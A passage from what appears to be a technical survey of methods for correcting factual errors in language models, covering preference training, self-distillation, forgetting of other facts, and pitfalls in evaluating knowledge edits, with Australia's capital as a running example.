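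F-DPO reduced the error share from 42.4% to 8.4% on Qwen3-8B and improved on the untrained model in six of seven cases. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, errors rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers it rates highly. On TruthfulQA, which gives better evidence because its answers are fixed, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 58.5% of the time, up from 50.0%.

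### Limiting the preference to false sentences or claims

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. If the preferred biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, DPO reinforces all ten, and it also discourages any true sentences in the rejected biography. Mask-DPO removes these sentences from the loss. With r for the log of a sentence's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

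L = −log σ(β[Σ r(true sentences in the preferred answer) − Σ r(false sentences in the rejected answer)])

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers to about 8,000 questions. For each question, the model wrote several answers, a hallucination detector labelled every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed a pair. On new questions, the share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask. However, the same detector produced these scores. The mask's advantage was much smaller when measured with FActScore, at 25.6% against 23.4% for ordinary DPO.

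Part of the improvement comes from the model writing less. In biographies, the average number of wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune left more wrong claims (24.0) but also kept more correct ones (15.9). A sentence-level mask also can't separate true facts from false ones in the same sentence.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) works at the level of individual claims, but uses reinforcement learning instead of pairs. It rewards the model by 1 − ε for each true claim and −ε for each false one, and applies the reward only to the tokens that state the claims. A claim with probability q of being true has an expected reward of q − ε, which is positive only when q is greater than ε. A developer can set ε higher to get fewer but safer claims. In the running example, though, this reward would still favour Sydney at first if q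 were taken to be the model's own probability of 0.60. Repeated sampling and checking would have to correct that.

Another way to narrow the preference is to make the two answers nearly identical, as *EAVer* (2026) does when training a fact-checking model. Independently sampled answers differ in length, style and the documents consulted, and a model trained with DPO can learn from any of these differences. EAVer instead changes only the verdict on a claim and keeps the rest of the record. It also balances the corrections, with 405 pairs that change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 that do the reverse, so that the model doesn't learn to reject every claim. The same design would suit facts. If the model calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the preferred answer would be the same text with Canberra in its place, and other pairs would have Sydney as the right answer.

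Using the model's own answer also avoids a problem that weakened FLAME's early experiments. When Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document to help it write the preferred answers, the trained model scored 39.4%, below the untrained model's 49.2%. They suggest that the different prompts caused the drop, but Lin and colleagues' explanation of FLAME's similar result would also fit.

### FENCE and poorly memorised facts

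Correcting every error in a preferred answer can introduce facts that the model barely knows, which carries the same risk as SFT on unknown facts. Xie, Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this with FENCE, a fact-checking model built on Llama 3 8B:

1. The model being trained writes several answers, and a larger model splits them into claims.
2. FENCE checks each claim against web pages, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph, and explains its verdict.
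3. For each false or unverified claim, the researchers ask the model being trained whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. If it replies "unknown", they remove the claim from the answer. Otherwise they correct it.
4. FENCE scores the original and revised answers, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones.

On the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Unlike Mask-DPO, this method also increased the number of correct claims, from 17.8 to 20.4 per biography, while wrong ones fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The model wrote more about well-known people and less about obscure ones, whom it more often declined to describe.

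Only a small part of this gain comes from removing poorly known claims. When the researchers corrected every error instead, the model still reached 64.4%. Removal was ahead by about one point in each of three settings, but this could easily be due to which 100 people were chosen for the test. The quality of the checker mattered more. FactTune reached 58.5% with the chat model as the checker and 60.9% with FENCE.

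FENCE's rule handles memorised errors better than Recall Rewrite does, because it deletes a claim only when the model expresses uncertainty, while Recall Rewrite deletes a claim whenever the model's own answers disagree with the correction. A model that has memorised Sydney as Australia's capital would probably label the false claim true, and FENCE would then replace Sydney with Canberra. But if the model is uncertain which city is correct, it might reply "unknown", and FENCE would then delete the claim instead of correcting it, even though this error would be easier to correct.

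### Preference training during a series of edits

Knowledge editing changes specific facts in a model by updating a small part of it. In lifelong editing, the updates arrive one after another, and each can damage the earlier ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) introduces GLIME, a method that adds preference training to lifelong editing.

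The preference pairs have nothing to do with the edited facts. They come from OpenHermesPreferences, a public set of general questions, each with two model-written answers that another model has ranked. One pair compares two replies about treatments for premature grey hair. For each edit, with u for one of these unrelated questions, GLIME minimises

L = −log p(new answer | edit prompt) − log σ(log p(better | u) − log p(worse | u)) + 0.1 × R

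where R is the average cross-entropy on three earlier edits. The preference term has no reference model. GLIME also removes from each update the directions that earlier edits used, so that new facts interfere less with old ones.

Many of the edits replace a true fact with a false one, such as that jazz began in Indonesia, so the experiment tests replacing answers in general, not only correcting them. The table shows how often the new answer appeared in free generation after all the edits. AlphaEdit did best overall of the six competing methods.

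| Facts and prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: AlphaEdit (%) | GLIME (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: AlphaEdit (%) | GLIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, original prompt | 60.4 | 83.0 | 20.1 | 77.2 |
| MQuAKE, reworded | 51.4 | 80.0 | 38.9 | 81.2 |
| ZSRE, original prompt | 53.8 | 67.0 | 35.4 | 41.7 |
| ZSRE, reworded | 45.1 | 59.8 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

The gains are large on MQuAKE and moderate on ZSRE. But when a question required the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, the Llama model with GLIME was right only 18% of the time, compared with 8% for AlphaEdit.

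In GLIME, the model learns the new facts mostly from the cross-entropy term, and the preference term mainly helps it remain usable. Without the preference term, the Llama model still gave the new answer to 82.6% of the original MQuAKE prompts and 74.5% of reworded ones. But its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 18.7% on unrelated questions, and from 63.3% to 1.4% on multiple-choice questions about the edits. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Jung and colleagues did not test preference pairs that set the new answer against the old one.

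### Preference pairs compared with token penalties

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the developer knows before training.

| Method | Needed in advance | Where it acts | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on a known error | The false token | That token | Another false answer may replace it |
| PRISM | A support score for each claim | Factual words in existing training answers | Lower confidence in true claims wrongly marked as doubtful |
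| DPO | A better and a worse answer | Every token from the first difference onwards | The true answer may lose probability |
| Mask-DPO | A label for each sentence | True sentences in one answer, false ones in the other | Shorter answers with fewer true facts |

Like a penalty, a preference pair does not require the correct fact, because the better answer can omit the doubtful claim, as in FENCE. Token penalties are more precise when one word is wrong, but preference pairs are more practical when the error runs through a whole explanation and cannot be traced to a single token.

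DPO doesn't directly lower the logits of wrong answers outside the training pair, so it can also replace one error with another. Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, Melbourne 0.30 and Canberra 0.06. A DPO step that lowers Sydney's logit by 1 and raises Canberra's by 1 leaves Sydney at 0.30, Canberra at 0.23 and Melbourne at 0.41, which makes Melbourne the most likely answer. A second such step puts Canberra ahead, at 0.51 to Melbourne's 0.35. Training with cross-entropy on Canberra instead lowers Melbourne's logit as well as Sydney's.

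DPO itself adds only a moderate amount of computation. Each example has two answers to process instead of one, and the reference model's probabilities can be computed once and stored because neither that model nor the pairs change. Finding the pairs takes much more work. If FactTune's training biographies contained about 26 claims each, as the Llama 1 test biographies did, the version that scores claims without a reference text would need some 1.5 million sampled answers for 296 people. A developer with a checked list of errors can avoid this sampling by editing the model's own false answers. Unless the false statement is hard to isolate, ordinary SFT on the true answer is still the simpler first attempt, and preference pairs can be kept for errors that remain.

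## Keeping other facts intact

Every loss described so far corrects a fact by changing weights that the model also uses for other facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can forget well-known facts as it learns unknown ones, and replaying old data gives only partial protection. Kaplan and colleagues tested two other remedies, freezing part of the model and self-distillation, and looked for the cause of the forgetting. Their experiments mostly add facts. When the goal is to replace a memorised error, self-distillation has a further problem, because the old model it is meant to preserve also contains the error.

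### Forgetting under ordinary SFT

The main experiments use Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers sorted facts with SLiCK and trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts together. The facts covered four relations: the country of a place, the capital of a country, the language of a creative work, and the country of origin of a creative work. The researchers held out a separate set of HighlyKnown facts about the same relations, so a fall in accuracy on that set measures hallucination in the narrow sense.

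During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When the researchers trained only on the known facts, held-out accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. The forgetting therefore came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

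### Freezing part of the model

If the training data doesn't need to teach any facts, a developer can freeze the weights that store them. Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of the network, froze the rest, and measured the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
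| Feed-forward layers, output weights only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward layers, input weights only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers, all weights | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Whole model | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

Held-out accuracy falls as the model learns more new facts, whichever part of the model is trained. Training only the attention layers preserves old facts because it teaches almost no new ones, so it can't correct an error when the model doesn't already know the right answer. It might still help when the model already ranks the right answer second, as with Canberra in the running example, but the experiment didn't test this.

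The results for larger models are less clear. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers write that preventing forgetting required training just one group of attention weights rather than all of them. But in their figures, training all the attention weights did slightly better than training any single group. A developer who plans to freeze weights in a larger model should check held-out facts first.

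### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains the whole model but penalises changes in its output probabilities. A frozen earlier copy, the teacher, reads the same training text. With q_t for the teacher's probabilities at token t and p_t for those of the model in training, the loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ × (τ²/n) Σ_t D(q_t, p_t)

where n is the number of tokens and D is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Targeted Negative Training. Both sets of probabilities use the temperature τ. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

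The teacher was a checkpoint saved after one epoch of training on the known facts, when the model had learned the format but had not yet begun to forget. Using a teacher from before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy. Teachers from after the first epoch protected old facts less the later they were saved.

The researchers compared this penalty with methods that restrict the weights directly. Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero. A distance penalty pulls them back towards their earlier values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but pulls important weights back more strongly. The table shows results for these methods and LoRA at their best settings.

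| Training | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Distance penalty | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| EWC | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Self-distillation limited the fall from the peak to about 2 points and reduced new learning by only about one point. EWC could reach 86.9% on old facts, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The comparison slightly disadvantages EWC, which normally uses the original training data to decide which weights matter. That data wasn't available, so the researchers used the known training facts. On the 7B and 8B models, held-out accuracy was 85–86% after ordinary SFT and about 95% with self-distillation.

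The effect on less secure facts matters too, since many corrections concern them. These figures are approximate accuracies on facts outside the training set:

| Held-out facts | Before training (%) | Ordinary SFT (%) | Self-distillation (%) | SFT on known facts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 93 | 80 | 92 | 95 |
| MaybeKnown | 64 | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| WeaklyKnown | 15–17 | 14 | 13 | 4–5 |

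Ordinary SFT did the most damage to MaybeKnown facts, and self-distillation recovered most of the loss. In the last row, training only on facts that the model knew well eliminated most of its ability to produce WeaklyKnown ones, which is surprising because this looks like the safest choice. The Australian example is WeaklyKnown, so training on familiar facts could make Canberra harder to recover.

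### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data isn't a list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca instructions. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the model had answered reliably before.

| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT (%) | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation (%) | 82.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
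| Attention layers only (%) | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

The researchers report a loss of 7.4 points for ordinary SFT, 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. They measure all three losses from 86.9%, the highest factual score in any run. Ordinary SFT reached that score at epoch 3, so stopping it there would have given the best result in the table. From its starting score, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or six questions. Self-distillation and attention-only training do give steadier results, but the test is too small to show much more than that.

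Neither remedy clearly harmed answer quality. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, up from about 39% before training. The untrained model's score varied by two points between runs, so self-distillation's lead over SFT may be due to chance.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

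One explanation is that SFT teaches the model to imitate answering, whether or not it knows the answer. Another is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. A third is interference, where learning a fact about one subject also changes the answers for subjects that the model represents similarly. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by inventing places and teaching the model which country each was in.

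Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and countries were otherwise alike, and the model learned every new fact in both cases. A million name-like places cut held-out accuracy by 39 points, while the same number of random identifiers cut it by at most 4. Both kinds of name should do equal harm if SFT simply taught a habit of answering, or if capacity were the limit and the harm depended on how many facts the model learned, so the difference is evidence against both explanations.

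Replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones produced intermediate results. Similarity here is the average cosine between the untrained model's last-layer vectors for the invented places and those for real cities.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
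| One random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made far less difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random codes, a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points.

These results are evidence against a simple capacity limit, but a narrower version of the first explanation could still be true. A prefix such as "Loc_" marks a question as a new kind, so the model could learn to guess freely on such questions without changing its answers about real cities. A name like Bergadena doesn't mark the question in this way. The graded names make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The experiment also used only one relation and one small model.

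Measurements inside the network support interference as the explanation. Under ordinary SFT, the vectors for held-out places drifted by about 11% when training used name-like places and about 5% when it used random identifiers. Self-distillation on name-like places also kept the drift near 5%. The penalty's effect came mainly from the likely answers. Applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as using the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

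Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, overwrote individual facts in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, then asked the models about facts linked to the overwritten ones through shared people, places or things. Similar spelling barely predicted which answers became wrong, with a correlation of 0.05. This doesn't refute the interference explanation, because spelling is a poor measure of similarity inside the model, but it does mean that developers can't find the facts at risk by looking for similar names. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to go wrong.

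In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model learned two separate sets of facts and then trained on new facts that overlapped with only one of them. Recall of the overlapping set stayed mostly intact, while recall of the other set collapsed, recovered without further training on it, and later declined again. So the facts that overlap with new training aren't always the ones forgotten most, and a model can still store some of the facts it fails to recall. The vectors for the old facts moved together in that study, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that such vectors also moved relative to one another.

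### An associative-memory model

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as a single matrix. Each subject x has a key k_x, a list of numbers that represents it, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. The store adds up one product for every fact:

W = Σ_x u_answer(x) k_xᵀ

and the logit of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

Asking about Milan therefore retrieves a mix of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its subject's key is to Milan's. Italy should get the most weight, but the countries of similar cities also contribute.

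One SFT step on a new subject j with answer a adds another product to W. For some other subject h, it changes the logit of answer y by

η × u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × (k_j · k_h)

where η is the step size and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for subject j. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. It decides how much of the change reaches subject h.

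Suppose that the model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece and currently gives Greece and Italy a probability of 0.1 each. If the output vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, a step of size 1 raises Greece's logit for Bergadena by 0.9 and lowers Italy's by 0.1. With an overlap of 0.7, Milan receives seven-tenths of both changes, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.7. With an overlap of 0.1, it shrinks by only 0.1. If Italy starts 3 ahead, and the model takes one such step for each of several new places in Greece, the lead changes as follows:

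| New places in Greece | Italy's lead for Milan, overlap 0.7 | Italy's lead for Milan, overlap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

After the fifth name-like place, the model puts Milan in Greece.

Real training sets spread their answers over many countries, so the pushes partly cancel. What is left behaves like random noise, and its size grows with the square root of

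S = (number of new facts) × (average squared overlap)

The chance of forgetting a fact then rises with η√(S/d), where d is the length of the keys, and falls as the right answer's lead grows. It would take 49 times as many facts with an overlap of 0.1 as with an overlap of 0.7 to do the same harm, because 0.7² is 49 times 0.1².

The formula ranks the four kinds of invented name correctly, but it handles the number of facts poorly. If the similarities in the earlier table are the overlaps, a million random identifiers have an S of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do more harm, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places. Much of the 0.45 may be similarity that any two strings share and that doesn't affect recall. The researchers describe their model as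 qualitative, and using it that way is safest.

Under this model, replacing a confident error should disturb other facts more than replacing a hesitant one. Sydney's logit is 0.7 above Canberra's when their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, and 4.6 above when they are 0.98 and 0.01. Training has to remove the whole lead, and if the keys represent whole questions, a question with an overlap of 0.7 receives seven-tenths of the change. If Sydney is the right answer to that question, its lead over Canberra there would shrink by about 0.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. This is an inference from the model, but it agrees with the finding by Clemente and colleagues that contradicting old facts does more damage than adding new ones.

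It also suggests why limits on the weights worked poorly. They restrict the size of a change, which is a poor guide to which facts the change will affect. *MixSD* (2026) independently supports this explanation. In three Qwen3 models, the size of the weight change correlated only weakly with the loss of general ability (0.02 to 0.34), while a measure of whether the change affected sensitive weights correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82).

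### When the teacher holds the error

Kaplan and colleagues applied the distillation term to the whole training batch, including the new facts. For an unknown fact, the teacher has no right answer to preserve. For a memorised error, it actively supports the wrong one. At the position where Canberra is the target, cross-entropy asks for a probability of 1 and the teacher asks for its own probability. If both terms cover the same tokens and τ is 1, they balance at

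p(Canberra) = (1 + λ q(Canberra)) / (1 + λ)
p(Sydney) = λ q(Sydney) / (1 + λ)

| λ | Hesitant error (teacher 0.60 / 0.30): Sydney | Canberra | Memorised error (teacher 0.98 / 0.01): Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Canberra becomes more likely than Sydney only if λ × (q(Sydney) − q(Canberra)) is below 1, so a strong distillation term can keep a memorised error in place however long training lasts. At λ = 1, Canberra is only slightly more likely. The correction would look complete under greedy decoding, but almost half of sampled answers would still be Sydney. The temperature of 0.5 that Kaplan and colleagues used weakens the teacher's influence, which raises Canberra's probability to about 0.63 and lowers Sydney's to about 0.37. That fits their finding that the model could still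 learn over 93% of the new facts, although they didn't report separate results for facts it had initially got confidently wrong.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) derives the same conflict for models that learn from a separate teacher. Once a model gives the right answer a higher probability than its teacher does, the distillation term can lower that probability.

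Using the reverse form of the divergence may not correct an error that the model has already memorised. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse form weights corrections by the model's own probabilities and can settle on an answer that the model already favours, which would be Sydney for a model that has memorised that error. The reverse form did better in *ErrOPD* (2026), where the models started without the error and learned from a teacher that made it in about 2% of its outputs. Models trained with forward divergence made the error in 1.5% of their outputs, while those trained with reverse divergence made it in none of 6,400.

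### Where the distillation term should apply

The simplest solution is to switch the term off where the teacher is wrong:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_t a_t D(q_t, p_t)

with a_t = 0 at the tokens that state the corrected fact and 1 elsewhere. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the term would still cover the first five words but not the last. This is an inference from the arithmetic above, and so are three further precautions:

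- The term should not cover rewordings of the corrected question, because the teacher would answer Sydney to those as well.
- It should not cover consequences of the error, such as the city where the Australian parliament sits.
- It should cover questions about similar subjects that the teacher answers correctly, including some to which Sydney is the right answer.

Self-distillation preserves errors as well as facts, so a developer should check the teacher's answers against a reliable source before using them. Restricting the distillation term to the teacher's most probable tokens wouldn't help, because a memorised error is always among them. If the teacher wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, deleting Sydney from its probabilities, as in Targeted Negative Training, could lead the model to favour Melbourne over Canberra.

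Zhang and colleagues tested half of this idea. They overwrote true facts with false ones, 100 at a time, and applied a distillation term only to 100 questions about other facts. The table shows how many held-out facts the model answered correctly before this training but incorrectly afterward. Popular facts are those whose answers appear in many other facts.

| Model and facts overwritten | No distillation (%) | Random facts (%) | Facts similar to the updates (%) | Popular facts (%) |
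|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, CounterFact | 89.9 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, CounterFact | 76.5 | 68.5 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, MQuAKE | 89.7 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MQuAKE | 9.3 | 35.1 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular facts gave the best protection in all four cases, while protecting random facts almost quadrupled the damage in the last row. But most of the damage remained in the CounterFact tests, so protecting a hundred questions doesn't remove the need to check other facts. The researchers also don't report how many of the overwrites succeeded with the term in place, so it's unclear whether the term leaves corrections intact. Some of the protection could have come from the model learning the new answers less well.

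### Showing the teacher the correction

Another solution is to put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. The old model then supplies its own wording and general habits but no longer favors Sydney. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses this method to teach new facts. Its trained model reached 89% accuracy when the teacher's prompt included both a source text and a worked answer, compared with 75% when the prompt included only the text.

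Some versions of this approach train on text that the model writes itself. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that such text rarely contains the words of a new fact, because the model can't yet produce them. The teacher therefore has to write them.

*MixSD* uses the old model to generate the training answers in advance. It takes each token either from the model with the correct answer in its prompt or, with probability λ, from the model without it. It then trains on these answers with ordinary cross-entropy. With λ = 0.3, about three in ten attempts would name Sydney instead of the correct city, so the method must also reject wrong answers and try again.

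The researchers tested this by overwriting some stored facts from MQuAKE. Ordinary SFT learned the new answers but cut the average score on maths, coding and general knowledge to between 8% and 39%. MixSD learned them about as well and kept over 90% of the original score on the 4B and 8B models. MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, left general ability almost unchanged but installed only 53–70% of the edits. These results are the most direct evidence that a model can replace stored answers without badly damaging its other abilities, although the tests didn't include facts close to the edited ones. MixSD can also slow learning. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 4B model reached 18.8% after one pass of ordinary SFT and 10.5% after one pass of MixSD.

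Training can still damage related facts even when the teacher has seen the correction. In one setting of *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 97.0% to 85.5%. To counter this, the researchers wrote 60 more questions for each edit about the same subject but not the changed fact, and added the model's answers to the training data. For the Australian correction, such questions could cover the country's largest city, currency and head of state.

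## Testing whether a correction holds and how far it carries

After training a model on a correction, a developer needs to know whether the model will give the right answer in use. Even the obvious check, repeating the training question, gives results that depend heavily on how the developer scores the answers.

### Scoring with and without the correct tokens supplied

Researchers often score a model with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, as in training. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time. The teacher-forced score is 90%. In free generation, the model has to get all four right in a row, which happens only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) if its errors are independent.

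Forced scoring can also give credit for a wrong answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model that would have started its answer with "Illinois" gets the first token wrong. The scoring program then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute of Technology" easy to predict. If the name has four tokens and the model gets the last three right, it scores 75%, even though its own answer would have named the wrong employer.

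Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of scoring exaggerates success in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard factual question sets and tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong, then corrected its answers one at a time with up to six knowledge-editing methods, starting from the original model each time. With the scoring usual in knowledge editing, the corrections succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 39% under realistic conditions. On two older test sets, the averages also fell from about 96%, to 44% and 56%, so the new questions explain only a small part of the drop.

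GRACE and WISE, two methods that store corrections outside the original weights, lowered the average. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, and ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite the weights that seem to hold a fact, did better, succeeding 55–69% of the time.

The researchers changed the scoring one step at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions, to find the cause of the drop. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows before it. The figures are percentages.

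| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, correct tokens supplied, share of tokens matched | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own output | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
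| Answer runs to a natural stop, not the reference length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For the three better methods, removing the supplied tokens lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. Letting the answer run on lowered them more, by about 18 to 23 points, because the models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. For example, one model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day ended at noon on April 2nd. Another only repeated the name of a Nobel laureate, so part of this drop may reflect untidy answers instead of false ones.

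Scores are also too high when the test includes facts the model already knew. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B scored between 37% and 61% on three popular test sets before any editing. They built HalluEditBench, a test made from about 2,000 verified errors for each of three models. FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older sets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the three models.

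### Checking facts that should stay the same

Tests of unrelated facts have similar problems. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, a widely used editing test set, and its answers agreed with the reference answers on only 33%. Forced scoring credited the model with 40.6% of the tokens on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact.

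The researchers then used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts at once and varied the strength of the term that protects other facts over a 10,000-fold range. The forced score stayed between 39% and 43%, slightly above that of the unedited model. But as the protection weakened, the share of questions on which the model's most likely next token stayed the same fell from 83% to 29%. The usual score can also rank methods in the wrong order. AdaEdit scored 48% and MEMIT 43%, although AdaEdit left the most likely token unchanged on only 14% of questions, compared with 46% for MEMIT.

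Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, at the position where the answer begins. Two measures are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the share of the k most likely tokens that remain in the top k after the edit.

The divergence can reveal damage that an accuracy test misses, as in the earlier example of Australia's largest city. Training on the capital lowered Sydney's probability on the largest-city question from 0.90 to about 0.85, or to about 0.75 with a penalty on Sydney. The model still answers Sydney every time under greedy decoding, so an accuracy test finds no damage, but the divergence is about 0.01 after SFT alone and 0.07 with the penalty.

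A change in probabilities isn't always harmful, though. The model may have started to phrase its answers differently, or corrected another error. The measure also favours self-distillation, which trains the model to keep the same kind of divergence small. A developer should therefore also test the model in free generation and count the questions it answered correctly before training but gets wrong afterwards.

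General benchmarks can miss damage too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares one model that accepts facts placed in its prompt with models that each learned a single false fact from 10,000 documents. All of them scored about as well as the original model on academic questions and school maths, but the models trained on a false fact lost much of their ability to tell real places and companies from invented ones. Training on true facts may do less harm, but this result is a good reason to test more than general ability.

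### Seven tests for the Australian correction

The following tests start with the training question and move further away from it.

| Test | Example | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | What is the capital of Australia? | The model didn't learn the answer |
| Paraphrase | Name the Australian capital. | It learned the answer to one wording |
| Reversed question | Canberra is the capital of which country? | It learned the fact in one direction |
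| Consequence | In which city does the Australian parliament meet? | Related answers still follow the error |
| Long text | Write an introduction to Australia for new diplomats. | The error returns in contexts that training didn't cover |
| Pressure from a user | Are you sure? I've always read that it's Sydney. | The model gives up the right answer |
| Further training | Repeat the first question after training on other data. | Later training undoes the correction |

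The developer should sample several answers to each question and run the tests both before and after training. In HalluEditBench, unedited models answered some of the paraphrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions correctly, even though they had got the original question wrong. Without a baseline, the developer might credit the training with answers the model could already give.

### Paraphrases

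Fine-tuning did relatively well on paraphrases in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the success rate of the fine-tuning method FT-M fell from 58% on the original question to 55% on a paraphrase. MEMIT fell from 59% to 50%, and ROME from 61% to 47%.

Testing a correction only with the original question can be misleading. GRACE was one of the two best methods on HalluEditBench when the researchers repeated the exact question, but it did worse than the unedited model on other forms of the question. GRACE looks up corrections in a separate memory, and it probably fails to find the right entry when the wording changes. This would also explain why its score collapsed when Yang and colleagues put task instructions before the question.

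Huang and colleagues found that most other methods also brought little or no improvement on average across their different kinds of question. The exception was putting the correct fact in the prompt.

### Reversed questions

A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid test. "Canberra is the capital of which country?" has one right answer. But if a model learns that Scott McGrew is a journalist, it shouldn't name him whenever someone asks for a journalist.

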